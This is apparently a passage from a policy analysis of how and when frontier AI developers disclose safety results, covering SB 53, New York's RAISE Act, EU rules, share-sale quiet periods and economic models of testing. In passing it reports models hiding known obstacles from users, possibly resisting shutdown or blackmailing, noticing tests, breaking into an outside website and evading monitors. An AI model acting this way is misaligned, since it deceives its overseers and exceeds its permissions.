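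How much credit OpenAI deserves for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depends on what it gave up, which outsiders can't see. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* mentions prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI evidently sold the smaller model of the same generation. If GPT-6.1 Astra was barely better than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave up little, and safety was the most attractive of several true reasons for shelving it. If it was much better, OpenAI gave up the lead for seven weeks.

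OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. The card published that day, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Blocker Deception" and reports more cases of the model leaving out obstacles it knew about. That is close to the fault for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better in this respect than the withheld model, but outsiders can't tell because the public has figures for only one of them. If OpenAI had published a card for the withheld model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, readers could have seen what standard a model had to meet for release.

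### Slowing down around a share sale

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a six-week delay. Reports disagreed about what was being delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay applied to a model's release. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it applied to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were good enough. It had also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Neither measure had an end date.

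Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that well over a hundred people were moving to security, alignment and monitoring, and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also setting up restricted computing systems to protect its most sensitive model weights, which suggests that the next model had to wait for those systems anyway. The two reasons are compatible, but the more unavoidable the delay was, the less outsiders can infer from it about how careful Anthropic is.

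Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has its reputation in mind. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit and so push its rivals to copy them. He writes that new employees should tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. The developer wants outsiders to update their beliefs based on what it does, as in a signalling game. This is harmless if the practices are real. But outsiders can hardly check an announced start date for a training run themselves, and would have to rely on people such as the METR evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access.

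The delay would also be good news to safety advocates but bad news to investors, who would see products and revenue arrive later. A developer that cared mainly about its share price would sell shares before announcing a delay. Anthropic followed that order, announcing the delay after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

But the training run had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may not have decided to postpone it until about then. Lawyers also tend to advise companies to say little in public while they are selling shares. However, a company that had already made a decision important to investors would normally have to disclose it in the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers. Whether the timing was deliberate or just convenient depends on when Anthropic made the decision, and it hasn't published that date.

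Suspicion about Anthropic's timing had started earlier. On 4 June the company published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale only days before. This is weak evidence that Anthropic timed the report around the sale. More than five months passed between the filing and the sale, and Anthropic publishes on AI risk so often that it would have said something quotable near one of the sale's milestones whatever its motives.

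The prospectus gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, according to The Indian Express, almost twice as many as it gave to the business. It warned that models might resist being shut down, conceal or manipulate information, or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It also said that some capabilities might become evident only after release, and that models might notice when someone was testing them. The length of the risk section is weak evidence of candour, because securities law penalises companies for omitting a risk and seldom for listing too many.

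Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that companies' warnings about cyberattacks used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after 2011, when the regulator issued guidance and companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure. Similarly, investors would learn less from a general warning about blackmail than from a one-page account of a named incident, with the date, the number of test runs and a description of the failure. Anthropic had published that kind of account on its website in July.

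## What disclosure rules require, and by when

No American law set a deadline for xAI to publish a model card for Grok 4, released in July 2025, or for Google to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety report by release day. The European Union has its own deadlines, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), covers "frontier models", meaning those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

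New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It will require developers to file disclosures, publish their risk management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

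The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the exact deadlines are in the code, but a developer may refuse to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, and show compliance another way.

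### Release day

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

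"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google's argument that the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview came before the real release would therefore be weak under this law. Releasing a model only to selected partners, as with Claude Mythos Preview, also seems to count as deployment. But developers decide for themselves when a modified model is different enough to need a new report, so whether OpenAI owed a separate card for GPT-5.4 Pro depends largely on OpenAI's own criteria.

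The missing cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 don't by themselves prove a breach, because the law doesn't require the report to have a particular name or to be part of a card.

In Europe, a signatory of the code must give a detailed report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can accept an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, which is about as long as Google took to publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

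Large developers in California must also publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### After an incident

| Rule | Event | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |
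| California | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | State regulator |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
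| EU code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

The New York figure comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require either death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

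The OpenAI model that got into the Australian Medicare statistics site hurt nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident to California unless it fell under SB 53's fourth category. If it did, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the state, counted from the day the company discovered the breach rather than the day it happened. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim.

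Incident reports in California are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined data, so outsiders will be able to count incidents but not tell which developers were involved. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

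### Models that only staff use

Developers often use a model internally for weeks before they release it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and it notifies the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must also report incidents involving internal models if the incidents are serious enough.

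The EU can require notification earlier, while a model is still in training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will cross it. But the preamble says that the Act's duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It is less clear whether this covers a model that helps build the next commercial one.

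### Redactions, penalties and federal law

A developer can redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The EU code lets signatories leave sensitive commercial details out of public summaries, but the AI Office gets the unredacted report.

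California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for late or missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has duties but can't be fined under this clause. New York's governor announced a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

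SB 53 gives way to federal law, but Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts to override state AI laws up to late November, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors released an outline of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

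### First enforcement in California

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI promised in a framework published in May to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had no such ratings. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

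OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The GPT-6 Astra card came out on release day, so the dispute in that case is about the card's contents. Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that the law is also unclear on what counts as violating a developer's own framework.

California has relied on laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face when he served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according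 to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB 53, he could seek only fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). It calls for four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

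By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

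The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no regulatory requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have a date for hiring auditors but not for finishing audits, and the auditors report to the board committee. The roadmap is the only item the companies have promised to announce. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's frontier AI law.

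### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the same kind of connection that customers use. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

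Both companies have since made longer arrangements. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. METR decides what to report, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. They can refuse a delay, though an evaluator that hopes for access next year may find it awkward to do so.

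Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, with the evaluator saying whether any redaction affects its conclusions. A fixed quarterly date would let outsiders see when a report is late. Without one, they can't tell whether the company has asked to postpone a report or the evaluators haven't finished it.

### Quiet periods around a share sale

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has a legal reason to say less. The US Securities Act of 1933 restricts publicity that might stir up demand outside the prospectus, and the restriction changes as the sale proceeds:

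- Before the company publicly files its registration statement, it can't offer the shares to the general public, and regulators read "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that warms up the market.
- Between the filing and the regulator's approval, it can make written offers only through the prospectus and a few regulated documents.
- For 25 days after the sale, dealers in newly listed shares must still make the prospectus available, and lawyers usually advise the company to stay cautious.

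A company that breaks the rules on publicity before a share sale may have to postpone the sale or buy shares back from investors at the original price. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares began trading, and Google added the text to its prospectus to limit the risk.

The rules on share sales allow a company to keep publishing factual information that it regularly gives its customers. A routine system card should qualify, and SB 53's release-day deadline has no exception for share sales. Anthropic published cards in June and September 2026, between its reported confidential filing and its sale in November. An interview in which a chief executive predicts how far ahead the next model will be is much riskier. A share sale is therefore a poor excuse for not publishing a safety report, though it is a fair one for withholding forecasts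 and boasts.

Nor do the 25 days forbid news: Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay within them.

### Dates that no rule fixes

SB 53 doesn't specify when a developer must run a test. The results of the assessments a developer promised in its framework are due by release day, so it must finish those tests by then, but it needn't run tests it didn't promise. The 15-day limit for reporting incidents starts at discovery, and the law doesn't specify how often a developer must search its records. A developer can therefore overlook an intrusion like the Australian one for weeks without missing a deadline.

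Developers don't have to announce a planned release in advance. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Officials may therefore know a model's test results before the public knows the model exists. The government hadn't published the framework for this vetting by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

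California's SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model the developer shelves without deploying, so OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra's results indefinitely. The law also sets no deadline for correcting an honest mistake in a published card, such as the wrong medical scores in the GPT-6 Astra card. Under SB 53, developers can publish benchmark scores whenever they like, or not at all, as long as they don't mislead people about catastrophic risk.

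## What disclosure rules can and cannot correct

A legal deadline changes what outsiders can infer from a missing report. It also changes what developers do, including whether they run a test.

### What a deadline can do

When there is no deadline, a developer may have a harmless reason for releasing a model without a safety report. In the earlier example, where careful developers were silent almost as often as careless ones, silence lowered outsiders' estimate of the probability that a developer was careful from 60% to only 55%. Suppose a law requires the report by release day. Careful developers plan around the date and miss it 2% of the time, while careless ones, who fear a fine, miss it 20% of the time. A missed date then lowers the estimate from 60% to 13%. Meeting the date raises it only to 65%, because most careless developers meet it too, so outsiders have to read a punctual report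 to learn much about its developer.

When a rule names the tests a developer must run, outsiders also know that results exist. In Dye's model, this knowledge leads the developer to publish scores it would otherwise hide.

Deadlines shorten only the delay after a developer learns what it has to report. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 84 days after its model's breach. If a 15-day limit had applied from the day OpenAI discovered the breach, the email would have gone out about 73 days after the breach.

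Fines make suppression more expensive. In Hauser's model, the example developer could hide its problems for $200 million a year and would consider safety work only if hiding cost at least $220 million, so expected fines would have to add $20 million a year. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 20 violations every year. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $30 million for a developer with revenue of $1 billion, which would be enough if the Commission fined the developer that amount in two years out of three.

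### A duty to disclose can stop the testing

The main weakness of disclosure rules is that they can discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Matthews and Postlewaite concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being hazardous. Buyers pay 100 if they know it is safe and 40 if they know it is hazardous. A test that shows whether it is hazardous costs the firm 5. Buyers with no information pay the average, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. They can't see whether the firm has tested, and the firm can withhold a result but can't fake one.

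If disclosure is voluntary, the firm tests. Suppose buyers believed that firms never tested, and so paid 82 for a product without a result. A firm could then test in secret, charge 100 if the product was safe and keep quiet otherwise. With a 70% chance that the product is safe and a test that costs 5, it would earn 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 − 5 = 89.6 on average, more than 82. Other firms would do the same, and buyers would realise that silent firms were hiding a hazard. They would then pay only 40 for a product without a result.

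If the law requires firms to publish every result they have, and firms comply, then a firm that publishes nothing must not have tested. Buyers pay 82 for the untested product, so the firm skips the test and saves its cost.

| Rule | What silence means to buyers | Average earnings with a test | Earnings without a test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The product is hazardous | 77 | 40 | Yes |
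| Duty to disclose results | The firm hasn't tested | 77 | 82 | No |
| Duty to test and disclose | The firm broke the law | 77 | At most 82, minus the expected fine | Yes, if the expected fine is above 5 |

The firm earns 5 more under the duty to disclose than under voluntary disclosure, so an industry might welcome a rule that looks strict.

Enforcement also matters, because a firm may break the rule. If buyers pay 82 when the firm publishes nothing, and the expected fine for hiding a bad result is below about 25, the firm does better to test and hide bad results than not to test. Under a weak disclosure rule, the firm may therefore keep testing and hide some results, while a strong rule ends both the testing and the concealment.

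The example leaves out that firms often test in order to fix what they find. If the firm could make a hazardous product safe for 20, it would earn 70 + 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 89 by testing, and it would test under any of the three rules. A disclosure duty should therefore do little to discourage tests for faults that developers can repair cheaply, such as a known jailbreak. It is more likely to discourage tests for faults with no good remedy, such as a model's ability to evade its developer's monitors.

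Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a market in which testing costs some firms more than others. Suppose half the firms can test for 5 and the other half for 60. Under voluntary disclosure, only the first half test, and those with bad results don't publish them. Buyers can't distinguish these firms from the ones that never tested, so they pay 72 for any product without a published result. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tested and found a hazard would get 40, and an untested firm would get 82. Voluntary disclosure therefore makes testing more attractive, because it raises what a firm gets after a bad result and lowers what it gets if it doesn't test.

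Some firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model still test under a duty to disclose, because they can adjust their prices to the result. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the firm as to society. The firm would therefore skip a test that costs 5 and is worth 8 to society, because the test is worth 4 to the firm.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad results and a fair view of untested products, while voluntary disclosure produces more tests and more good results. They find no simple condition for choosing between the two rules, but if the government could control testing perfectly, compulsory disclosure would clearly be better.

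Real testing rules are narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer, whose own framework determines which risk assessments it must carry out. *Test Design* gives a reason for concern, finding that sellers who choose their own certification tests tend to settle on simple pass/fail ones, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

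If a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, buyers don't need to know the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. The firm still gains from testing because it can set a price that covers the harm. Liability for negligence alone doesn't remove buyers' need to know the risk, since firms in the model take the required care and owe nothing. Full liability would be harder to apply to AI, where the harm could exceed everything the developer owns.

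Testing and disclosure by themselves also do little for people who aren't customers. Suppose a hazardous product in the example harms bystanders by 100. Society would be better off if the firm tested its product and withdrew it if hazardous, giving up 40 to avoid a harm of 100. But buyers who know about the hazard still pay 40, so the firm will sell the product unless liability or a ban stops it.

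Searching for past incidents raises the same problem as testing. If the disclosure deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that expects bad news has a reason not to search its records. A rule could instead require a search every month.

### Reporting in private

Lawmakers can also reduce the harm disclosure does to developers by limiting who sees the results. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested safe harbours, which legally protect developers that report risks early. A safe harbour protects developers from fines but not from buyers' reactions, so it would encourage testing mainly among developers that worry more about fines than about losing buyers.

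*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that publishing details of internal monitoring could reveal weaknesses to attackers. It adds that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that show their safeguards are inadequate, which are the results outsiders would most want to see.

Charnock and colleagues describe the same trade-off for evaluators who work inside companies. If the findings stay private, developers may be more willing to give evaluators access, but the developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems and can receive a damaging report without changing anything.

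### How often to require reports

A regulator that sets regular reporting dates has to consider what firms do between them. Lee and Marinovic (2023), in *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, model a manager who learns at a random time whether the firm is good or bad and can pay to learn sooner. The manager publishes good news at once and hides bad news. While nothing appears, the market's estimate p that the firm is good falls at the rate

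(λ + Δ) × p(1 − p)

Here λ is the rate at which information reaches the manager without any search, and Δ is the increase in that rate that the market attributes to the manager's search. In one of the paper's illustrations, λ = 0.1, Δ = 0.25 and the starting estimate is 85%. If these are yearly rates, the estimate falls to 77% after five years of silence when the market thinks the manager isn't searching, and to 50% when it thinks the manager has been searching throughout.

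The manager therefore does nothing at first, then starts paying for information once the market has become too pessimistic, because a good result would correct the price. If the law sets a date on which the manager must reveal everything, good or bad, the manager stops searching shortly before that date. A bad result found then could stay hidden for only a few days, so the search would cost money and, as in the product example, gain nothing on average.

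AI developers would probably run fewer new tests in the weeks before a compulsory report. Requiring specific tests would prevent some of this drop. Unannounced reporting dates would spread the effect over the year, since developers wouldn't know when a date was close.

Lee and Marinovic also ask how often reports should be compulsory when the firm can secretly invest in quality. Frequent compulsory reports work best when investment is either very cheap or very expensive, because the market then has a fairly good idea of the firm's quality and the manager has less need to search for good news. When the cost of investment is in between, less frequent reports are better because they leave the manager a reason to find good news and publish it.

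Measuring success by the value of the firm leaves out the benefit of early warnings to other people. Also, a release-day disclosure rule already gives frequent deadlines to developers that release often. For Google, which publishes Gemini cards regularly, such a rule works much like a monthly report.

### Publicity in a race

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) shows that competition can cancel the help that more disclosure might give rival developers in avoiding each other's mistakes. In the paper's model, several firms consider the same risky project, and only the first to invest earns anything. If the project is bad, a firm may discover this through its own research, and a rival learns of that failure only with some probability.

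Suppose two developers are considering the same kind of product, which has a 50% chance of working. Launching it costs 0.7, and the first to launch earns 1 if it works. If it doesn't work, each developer discovers a fatal flaw at a rate of 0.8 a year. If both publish their failures immediately, the absence of any reported flaw quickly makes them confident, and they launch after a little over six months. If neither publishes, the earliest launch comes after nearly 13 months, because each worries that the other has found a flaw and quietly given up.

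Whether results are public or secret, the developer that launches is only 70% sure that the product works, so on average it just covers its cost. About 43% of bad products reach the market either way. Publicity lets the developers learn faster, but they use the time saved to launch sooner. Because secrecy delays the launches, a regulator would prefer it here if it thinks a failed launch does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a successful one does good.

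The result changes if the loser of the race also earns something and one developer is more open than the other. The less open developer has an advantage because it learns from its rival's failures and reveals fewer of its own. In this case, a rule that makes both more open raises their combined profits only up to a point. Beyond that point, the more open developer becomes confident sooner, and the other has to launch before it has made much use of what it learns.

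If launching costs 0.6 and the two developers' disclosure rates differ by a small fixed amount, the best policy depends on how much the follower earns from a product that works. If it earns less than 0.1, there should be as little disclosure as possible. At 0.175, the less open developer should publish about half its failures, and above 0.25, nearly all of them. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that regulators should weaken winner-take-all competition before promoting openness. They also find that a moderate reward for disclosure is better than a large one, since it often leads one developer to be open while the other isn't.

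These results cover profits but not harm to the public. They also concern failures that show a project is worthless. A flaw in widely used software, or a way agents escape from tests, is worth publishing for reasons unrelated to the race.

Publishing performance results can also affect safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, compares races in which rivals do and don't know each other's capabilities. Rivals that discover a large gap between them compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners on safety. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes a disaster more likely when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and less likely when luck plays a larger part.

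### Release dates that move

Rules that tie a report to a release are based on the assumption that the release date stays the same. A developer that needs two more weeks to finish a safety report can postpone the release or cut the tests short. The EU code reduces this pressure by letting the full report follow later, but people then use the model for a time without it.

Competition may decide whether a developer launches now or finishes testing first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that each face this choice. Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. The market is worth 1 in each of two periods if a system is safe, and an unsafe launch costs 1 in damages. Launching now loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Waiting for perfect tests would avoid that loss, so the two developers together would do better to wait.

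But a developer that launches first keeps a larger share of the market later, say 75% instead of half. If the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, this advantage is worth 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11, which is more than the loss, so both launch now whatever each expects the other to do. If the first to launch kept only 60%, the advantage would be worth less than 0.05 and both would wait. If the systems' safety is only partly linked, each may launch early solely because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

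Publishing safety reports on release day wouldn't stop two developers from racing to launch first, because both already know the risk and would still gain as much from being first. When testing is poor, a developer may instead wait for its rival to launch and learn from what goes wrong, and rules requiring prompt incident reports could even encourage this by making waiting more attractive. If both wait, neither learns anything from real use.

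Choi and colleagues propose that damages should first reflect the harm to society. The developer's share of the harm should equal its share of the total benefit, so if users gain twice as much as the developer earns in profit, the developer should pay for a third of the harm. Regulators should then reduce the advantage of being first, for example by supporting open-weight models. This last suggestion fits poorly with their model's assumption that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system, because nobody can withdraw weights that others have downloaded.

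A compulsory waiting period before release isn't an easy solution either. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) finds that developers would race to announce their models instead and lock in their quality before the wait begins, so the released models would be worse. Minimum quality standards work best in that analysis, provided regulators can measure quality.

The effect of a safety standard also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the second company can reduce safety. Stronger standards on both can benefit both, because each can rely on the other to meet them.

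### A safe harbour for announced silence

Most proposals ask developers to publish more. Buhai proposes letting them publish nothing during short quiet periods that they announce in advance. Rules would limit how often these periods occurred and how much of the year they covered. Developers would have to be quiet at different times, because Buhai expects silence across the whole industry to do harm. Regulators would control when a developer could be silent but not what it published.

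Buhai argues that quiet periods would raise total welfare, meaning the value of the firm plus the gains of its buyers. On this argument, the firm would stop wavering before upgrades, and buyers would lose little because the quiet periods would be so short. The point about wavering is weak, since a developer in Buhai's model can stop wavering without going silent.

The second claim depends on results arriving at random dates, so that a short gap rarely covers an important result. But developers publish most of their results around a release. If the rules allowed silence for 5% of the year, a developer with two major releases could publish nothing for the nine days before each, when buyers are deciding and may most need a safety report.

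Buhai's measure of welfare also omits people who neither own nor use the system. Suppose there is a 2% chance that, during a nine-day quiet period, a developer discovers that its agents can break into other companies, and that an immediate warning would save those companies $1 billion. The silence costs them $20 million on average, which Buhai's total would not include.

A safe harbour limited to performance results would avoid most of this harm, since developers would still have to publish safety reports and notify authorities and victims of incidents. It could also help outsiders, because a developer that stopped publishing outside its announced quiet periods would attract attention.

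Buhai's other proposal has fewer drawbacks. An independent body would certify how quickly a developer can undo an upgrade, using tests such as timing how long it takes to restore the previous version. Buhai wants this mainly to reduce distortions caused by debt. It would also limit the damage from a late safety report, since a developer that can quickly restore the old version can still act on the report.

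### What earlier mandates changed

Drug companies, like AI developers, know their own results before anyone else, and medicine has dealt with this kind of problem the longest. Health regulators make drug companies report trial results at every phase, but doctors who read journals didn't get the same information as regulators. *Negative results in science* (2021), an earlier version of the paper on races, cites a study of antidepressant trials that US regulators had used in approval decisions. Of the published studies, 94% had positive results, compared with 51% of all the studies, including unpublished ones. California's confidential incident reports could leave a similar gap between what officials and the public know.

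Without a mandate, selection can start before publication. The same paper cites a finding that studies with null results are 40% less likely to be published than those with statistically significant results, and 60% less likely to be written up. Leading medical journals addressed this kind of selection by accepting only trials that researchers had entered in a public register. Registration lets outsiders see that a result is missing, which they usually can't do with AI tests. If developers had to register the model versions they planned to test, they couldn't privately test many versions on a leaderboard and present the best score as the only one.

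Drug companies also use what they learn from rivals. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite research by Krieger showing that a company is more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology drops out, even though it then faces less competition. Public news of a rival's exit seems to save companies money on projects that would probably fail.

Financial disclosure rules have a mixed record. Lee and Marinovic note that the United States moved from requiring annual reports to half-yearly and then quarterly ones. The ban on private briefings seems to have made it harder for companies to time their disclosures, but the 2011 guidance on cyberattack warnings made those warnings less informative. AI rules should therefore work better if they require a dated result from a named test rather than a general statement of risk.

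Product labels have a similar limit. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, labels steered buyers away from bad AI systems, but even buyers who could identify the good system often didn't use it.

### What each rule leaves uncorrected

| Distortion | Rule that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports come out late | A release-day deadline with fines | Developers may shorten their tests, and a punctual report may still be poor |
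| Developers hide bad results | A duty to disclose, with fines larger than the gain from hiding | Developers may stop running tests whose results they fear |
| Developers don't test | A duty to run named tests | Dangers that the named tests don't cover |
| Developers don't look for past incidents | Compulsory searches at fixed intervals | Careless searches, which outsiders can't easily detect |
| Developers publish only their best scores | Public registration of tests before they begin | Readers who see only the launch post |
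| Developers launch early to beat rivals | Quality standards, liability and a smaller reward for being first | Standards that regulators can't measure well, and races between countries |
| Developers go quiet before a release | Short, announced quiet periods for performance results only | Buyers may commit themselves before they see an unfavourable result |
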